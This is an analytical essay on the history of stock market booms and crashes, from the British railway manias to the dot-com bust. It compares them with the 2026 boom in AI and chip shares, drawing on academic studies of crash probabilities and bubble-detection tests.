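Fama was right about average returns. The 40 industries returned 7% on average in the following year and about zero over two years, much the same as the market. But the industries that crashed lost 42% over the two years, while the others gained 46%. The industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before crashing, so a short seller who correctly identified every one would still have lost heavily at first.

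The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the earlier gain.

| Gain over two years, both in total and relative to the market | Cases that crashed within the next two years |
| --- | --- |
| Any industry at any time | 14% |
| At least 50% | 20% |
| At least 100% | 53% |
| At least 150% | 80% |

The last row is based on only 15 cases. In 31 other countries, Greenwood and colleagues found 107 cases of doubling, of which 53 ended in a crash.

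The fall in chip shares in 2026 nearly qualifies as another crash. The PHLX Semiconductor Index rose about 165% in two years, from about 5,500 in late June 2024 to a record close of around 14,600 in June 2026, and by 4 December it had fallen 36% from that record. A further drop of about 6% would bring the total fall to 40%, enough to count as a crash. The comparison is rough because Greenwood and colleagues use monthly figures and a broader group of companies. A crash in chip shares would hurt people who bought near the top, but it wouldn't show that the cloud companies will fail to earn back what they spent on chips.

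Greenwood and colleagues also found that, compared with booms that did not crash, those that did had usually seen a larger rise in volatility, more sales of new shares, bigger gains for young companies than for old ones, and a late, sudden rise in prices. Sales growth did not help to identify the American industries that crashed, so fast-growing revenue, which people often cite to defend AI share prices, gave shareholders no clear protection in the past. The large share sales of 2026 are a warning sign, and so is the rise in the chip index, which roughly doubled in the first half of the year.

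These percentages are less precise than they look, because many of the 40 cases belong to the same few booms. Four come from the technology boom of the late 1990s, and several more from 1929.

In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) repeated the test on industries from 1871 to 1938 and extended the modern data to 2024. Average returns after a boom were again unremarkable, but an industry whose shares had doubled in a year was more likely than usual both to crash and to boom again, because its shares had become more volatile. Greenwood and colleagues had instead found a shift towards losses, with only 18% of industries making another large gain. The two studies define booms differently, which may explain the disagreement. If Goetzmann and colleagues are right, a steep rise in AI shares is dangerous mainly because the shares could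 then move a long way in either direction.

Whole stock markets rarely lose all their gains after a boom. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015), a study of many countries since 1900, found that markets that doubled went on to lose all those gains about 10% of the time.

### Tests for explosive prices

Statisticians have tried to detect bubbles while they are still growing. The usual method estimates δ in

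price today = constant + δ × price yesterday + random change

If δ is 1, the price wanders without accelerating, as economists expect of an ordinary share over short periods. If δ is above 1, gains tend to produce further gains. At δ = 1.01, a price $100 above its base tends to gain another $1 the next day, and a price $200 above it tends to gain $2.

*Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2011) repeated this estimate with each new price and dated the start of the bubble to when δ was clearly above 1. For the Nasdaq index, that was mid-1995. The signal came too early to be of much use to a seller. The index was then at about 930, and even at the bottom of the crash in October 2002 it stood above 1,100. An investor who sold in mid-1995 and bought Treasury bills would have been ahead only around that low.

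Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adapted the test to shares whose volatility changes a lot, because the older version tends to misclassify turbulence as a bubble. They applied both versions to twelve large companies linked to AI, using prices from 2022 to early 2026. The older version detected bubbles in eleven of the companies, and the new one in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir, the memory-chip maker Micron, and TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. The episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended. Sarkar and Wells found no bubble in the Nasdaq index.

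Other researchers disagree about the Nasdaq. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) used a version of the test designed for repeated bubbles and found a bubble in the index and in six of the Magnificent Seven between December 2022 and January 2025. Their *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026) again reports exuberance in most of the seven. If two careful tests reach opposite conclusions about the same index, the results depend too much on the choice of statistical method for either to be strong evidence.

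A more basic problem is that a company's profits can also grow explosively. For the 1990s, Phillips and colleagues could at least check that dividends on Nasdaq shares weren't accelerating along with prices. Sarkar and Wells test prices alone, and they count it in their method's favour that Nvidia's bubble began around an unexpectedly good earnings report. But good earnings would also raise the price if there were no bubble. The "collapse" they date to August or September 2024 (the paper gives both) was only a pause in the rise, since Nvidia's shares were at about $147 that November, higher than at any time during the supposed bubble.

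### British railways in the 1840s

The first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by the early 1840s several lines were paying good dividends. Campbell quotes an 1845 pamphlet for investors on how to value railway shares. By its method, a share that paid £10 a year was worth £250 if money earned 4% elsewhere. This is £10 / 0.04, the present value of a dividend that lasts forever but never grows. For buyers at that price to do well enough, existing railways only had to stay as profitable as they were.

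High share prices led promoters to plan many new railway lines. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. In 1847, investors put about £44 million into construction, almost as much as the national government budget. As a share of the economy, that was equivalent to more than $1 trillion in the United States in 2010.

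Shareholders did badly in the British railway boom of the 1840s. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) reports that an index of railway shares fell by 66% between August 1845 and April 1850. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had risen from £50 to £120 but fell to £20 by the end of 1849.

The companies that built the lines also fared poorly, although traffic kept growing. Between 1847 and 1850, the ten largest railways' receipts rose by 44% while the length of their lines rose by 110%, so receipts per mile fell by nearly a third. By 1850, an average mile of British railway had cost about £35,000 to build and took in about £2,080 a year. If running costs used up half of that, the return was about 3%, which was less than the railways' cost of capital and roughly what a government bond paid without the risk of owning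 a railway.

British railway users got a national network within a few years. Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the country's economy as a whole came out ahead. The Economist wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country as feats of engineering, but "commercially, they are great failures".

Campbell and Turner checked the lists of people who had subscribed for shares in new railway lines in the 1840s. They found that merchants provided about 31% of the capital, while clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors of the time, provided 1.2%. (The lists don't show who bought the shares later.) So the premise that informed people risk their own money held fairly well, but these investors' expectations still proved wrong.

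Historians disagree about how far investors were to blame. Odlyzko argues that reliable figures available at the time showed there would be too little traffic to pay for all the new lines. Campbell blames investors less, because he found that share prices predicted the next few years' dividends reasonably well. After allowing for that short-term dividend growth, he found that railway shares were no more expensive than those of banks, docks and insurers. But prices did not predict dividends further ahead. Share prices in 2026 could similarly be a good guide to AI profits in 2027 but a poor one to profits in 2032, when competitors will have finished the data centres they are building now.

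### Electricity and radio in the 1920s

Investors who expected electricity and radio to spread quickly in the 1920s were right. Between 1920 and 1930, the share of American homes with electricity rose from about a third to about two-thirds, and the share with a radio rose from almost none to 40%.

The most famous share of the decade belonged to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made radios and owned a broadcasting network. It had never paid a dividend on its ordinary shares. At its peak in September 1929, the price was about $115, or roughly 70 times that year's profit per share. Suppose buyers required 9% a year, expected no dividends for ten years, and thought that the share would then trade at a more normal 15 times profits. Profits would have had to grow to

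70 × 1.09^10 / 15 ≈ 11 times their 1929 level

That means growth of 27% a year for ten years. By 1932 the shares had fallen by about 98%.

Many electricity companies belonged to holding companies that had bought them with borrowed money. In the largest groups, one holding company owned another, with debt at each level, so a modest fall in the power stations' income could wipe out the shareholders at the top. Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed this way in 1932, though its power stations kept running under new owners.

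The Great Depression makes the electricity boom hard to interpret. The Dow Jones average of utility shares fell by nearly 90% from its peak to its 1932 low, but so did the average of industrial shares. Excessive hopes for electricity therefore can't explain most of the loss.

In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (2008), Tom Nicholas measured the quality of companies' patents by how often inventors still cited them from 1976 onwards, which nobody in 1929 could have known. During the 1920s, investors increasingly paid more for companies with better patents. The crash did not significantly lower the value of patents relative to that of factories and other physical assets.

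So investors seem to have been good at telling which companies had important inventions, and innovation was a real reason for the rise in prices. This supports the idea that share prices are a better guide to how companies rank against each other than to what the whole market is worth. But Nicholas found that for most of the 1930s, shares in high-technology companies didn't earn significantly better returns than shares in low-technology ones, even though the high-technology companies kept producing valuable patents.

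### The internet and telecommunications, 1995 to 2002

The Nasdaq index rose from about 750 at the start of 1995 to 5,049 on 10 March 2000, then fell 78% in two and a half years. It didn't regain its peak until 2015. Many professional investors suspected that prices were too high, but hedge funds bought technology shares to profit while prices rose, and analysts at banks that wanted the companies' business kept recommending the shares.

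Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, held much the same position in the dot-com boom as Nvidia does in the AI boom. In March 2000 it was worth about $550 billion, around 200 times its profit for that financial year. On the same assumptions as for RCA, its profit would have had to grow 32-fold in ten years, from $2.7 billion to about $85 billion, to justify that price. Its actual profit in 2010 was $7.8 billion. Cisco had tripled its revenue by 2025, but its shares fell by almost 90% and did not climb back above their March 2000 price until December 2025.

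Amazon is the usual counterexample. Its shares lost 94% between December 1999 and the autumn of 2001. By March 2026, the company was worth $2.3 trillion by Sarkar and Wells's figures. Someone who bought at the 1999 peak and held until then would have had about 40 times their money, a return of 15% a year.

In 1999 nobody could know which internet retailer would win. Suppose an investor had put equal amounts into ten of them, including Amazon, and the other nine went bankrupt. The whole investment would have grown fourfold in 26 years, or about 5% a year. Even with one of the most successful companies in history among the ten, that is less than most investors require from risky shares.

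Most of the physical investment went into telecommunications. American telecom companies roughly doubled their yearly capital spending between 1996 and 2000, then cut it by about half over the next three years. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003), by Elise Couper, John Hejkal and Alexander Wolman of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, links this rise and fall to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone markets to competition, and to very high expectations of internet traffic.

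Those expectations came partly from a false statistic. Executives at the telecom company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko estimated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic grows 16-fold if it doubles every year and about 25,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days. Demand for the networks grew extremely fast, but not nearly enough to fill them.

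Odlyzko puts the cost of new long-distance fibre networks in the United States at around $100 billion. By 2002, companies were using less than a tenth of the fibre. Some spare fibre made sense, because most of the cost is in digging the trench, and extra strands can be laid while it is open. But many companies had dug trenches along the same routes, and better equipment was letting each strand carry far more traffic, so prices collapsed.

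Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $22 billion of assets on its books, and a Singaporean company bought a controlling stake for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July after its accounting fraud came to light. Businesses and households got cheap bandwidth for years afterwards, and video services that would have been far too expensive in 1999 became possible. As with the railways, users gained a great deal, and so did some investors who bought the networks after the crash, but most of the people who had paid to build them did not.

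### How shares in a successful technology can fall without anyone being wrong

Pástor and Veronesi argue in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that shares in a new technology can soar and then slump even if investors are rational and the technology succeeds. At first, the technology is such a small part of the economy that its failure would hardly hurt investors who spread their money widely, so they don't require much extra return for the risk. If early results are good, the shares rise.

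Good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once that happens, nobody can avoid its risk by diversifying, because if it performs poorly, profits and wages fall everywhere. Investors then require a higher return, so the price falls.

A simplified example uses the formula price = D / (r − g), with payments growing 4% a year.

| Stage | Expected payment next year (D) | Required return (r) | Price |
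| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early, with uncertain prospects | $3 | 7% | $100 |
| Good results, but the technology stays small | $5 | 7% | $167 |
| Good results, and the whole economy adopts it | $5 | 10% | $83 |

After the good results, investors don't yet know which of the last two rows will apply. If they think the two are equally likely, the price rises from $100 to about $125. If the economy then adopts the technology, the price drops by a third, even though investors never lowered their profit forecast.

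Nobody could have made money by predicting that drop, because the price was equally likely to rise to $167. But a historian who studies only technologies that transformed the economy will see prices rise and then fall every time, and may conclude that investors always get carried away.

The theory predicts that shares in the new technology will move more closely with the rest of the market as it spreads. Pástor and Veronesi found this pattern in American railway shares before the Civil War and in technology shares around 2000. But their mechanism probably doesn't explain most of the dot-com crash. In the example, a price of $167 would fall by 78% only if the required return rose from 7% to almost 18%. The bankruptcies and Cisco's actual profits also show that many investors' forecasts were badly wrong.

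For AI, the theory mainly implies that not every fall in AI shares means investors have lost faith in the technology. If AI is becoming a risk to the whole economy, other shares should fall alongside AI shares. They did in the week to 20 November 2026, but a rise in interest rates would have had a similar effect.

### Booms that nobody remembers

Some booms end well, but people tend to remember those simply as growth. Lists of famous manias leave them out, which makes it seem that every boom ends in disaster. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of American health-care shares, which more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

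The best example of a technology boom whose investments paid off is the British railway mania of the mid-1830s, which historians seldom mention. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes how investors spent the equivalent, as a share of the economy, of about $2 trillion in the United States. The speculation was wild and share prices collapsed, but the lines built in those years turned out to be profitable. Within a few years, people thought the boom had ended too soon.

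The success of railway investment in the 1830s contributed to its failure in the 1840s. Investors had seen sceptics proved wrong about railways, so they had a reasonable excuse for ignoring the next warnings. People make a similar inference when they dismiss doubts about AI because doubts about Amazon or Google proved wrong.

Selection affects studies of investors' beliefs too. In *Bubble Beliefs*, Stolborg and Greenwood (2025) looked at American shares that soared and then crashed, and found that journalists rarely used the word "bubble", even during the crash. Newspapers have discussed an AI bubble constantly since 2025. To judge whether that makes a crash less likely, we would also need to know how often journalists use the word about shares that soar and don't crash. The railway mania of the 1840s ended in a crash despite having many prominent critics.

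The long-run evidence is also biased in the opposite direction, because most of it comes from the United States, whose stock market survived and grew to be the world's largest. Goetzmann and colleagues warn that investors in pre-revolutionary Russia would have drawn a different conclusion about how markets recover.

### 2000 and 2026

AI in 2026 resembles the dot-com boom in some respects that matter for investors and differs in others.

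| | Around 2000 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price relative to next year's forecast profits | About 60 times for the Nasdaq 100 | About 17 times for the S&P 500's technology companies in November |
| Analysts' forecast of long-term profit growth, S&P 500 | 18.6% a year at the peak | 20.2% a year in June |
| Use of the new capacity | Most long-distance fibre unused | AI developers short of computing power |
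| Life of the main asset | Decades for fibre | Three to six years for chips |
| Main borrowers | Telecom companies with few other sources of profit | Very profitable hyperscalers, and weaker companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave |

The clearest difference from 2000 is that AI companies' profits have risen along with their share prices. Euronews (2025) reports that AI-related shares had produced about 75% of the S&P 500's returns and about 80% of its earnings growth since ChatGPT's release. The Daily Upside reports that the Nasdaq 100 traded at 60 times profits in 2000 and 32 times when it made the comparison. According to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*, Goldman Sachs calculated in October 2025 that share prices implied implausibly high long-run dividend growth, though lower than in 2000.

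A low multiple of forecast profits is reassuring only if the forecasts are right. The table's long-term growth forecasts come from Fortune (2026), which quotes Owen Lamont as saying that such optimism is another way 2026 resembles 1999.

Cisco's business also kept growing after its share price began to fall. By late January 2001, its shares had lost about half their value, yet it had just had a record quarter, with sales 55% higher than a year before. In the next quarter, sales fell by 30%. Cisco's customers had been spending money raised from investors, and they cut their orders when that funding stopped. Nvidia's shares likewise fell in November 2026 while its sales were still growing fast. Nvidia's largest customers are much richer than Cisco's were, so a sudden halt in orders is less likely, but Nvidia's record sales are not strong evidence against one.

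Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could survive a complete loss on several years of AI spending, whereas Global Crossing could not survive its own losses. Their shareholders would bear most of the loss, though the share that would fall on lenders has grown quickly in 2026. Oracle and CoreWeave look more like the telecom companies because they depend on borrowed money and on a few customers who may not be able to pay.

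If AI companies have overbuilt, they will probably leave less for later users than the telecom companies did. Fibre that was unused in 2001 could still carry video in 2008, but surplus chips from 2026 will be close to worthless by 2033. The buildings and power connections will still be useful. However, AI developers are using nearly all the chips they can get, so customers are already receiving much of the benefit.

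Fortune (2026) describes a chart showing software shares, silver and chip shares booming and slumping in turn during 2026, as investors changed their minds about who would profit from AI. By 10 July, chip shares were nearly 80 percentage points ahead of the Magnificent Seven for the year, according to State Street Global Advisors (2026). Investors were favouring the companies that sell AI equipment over most of the companies that have to earn back what they spend on it.

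The dot-com boom also ended in stages. Amazon's shares peaked in December 1999, Cisco's in March 2000, and those of the optical-fibre maker Corning around the start of September 2000. The Nasdaq fell by 37% between March and May 2000, rose by about a third over the next two months, and then lost nearly three-quarters of its value.

By early December 2026, the chip index had fallen by almost the same percentage as the Nasdaq had by May 2000. But the chip index had also fallen about 40% between July 2024 and April 2025, and it then quadrupled over the next fourteen months.
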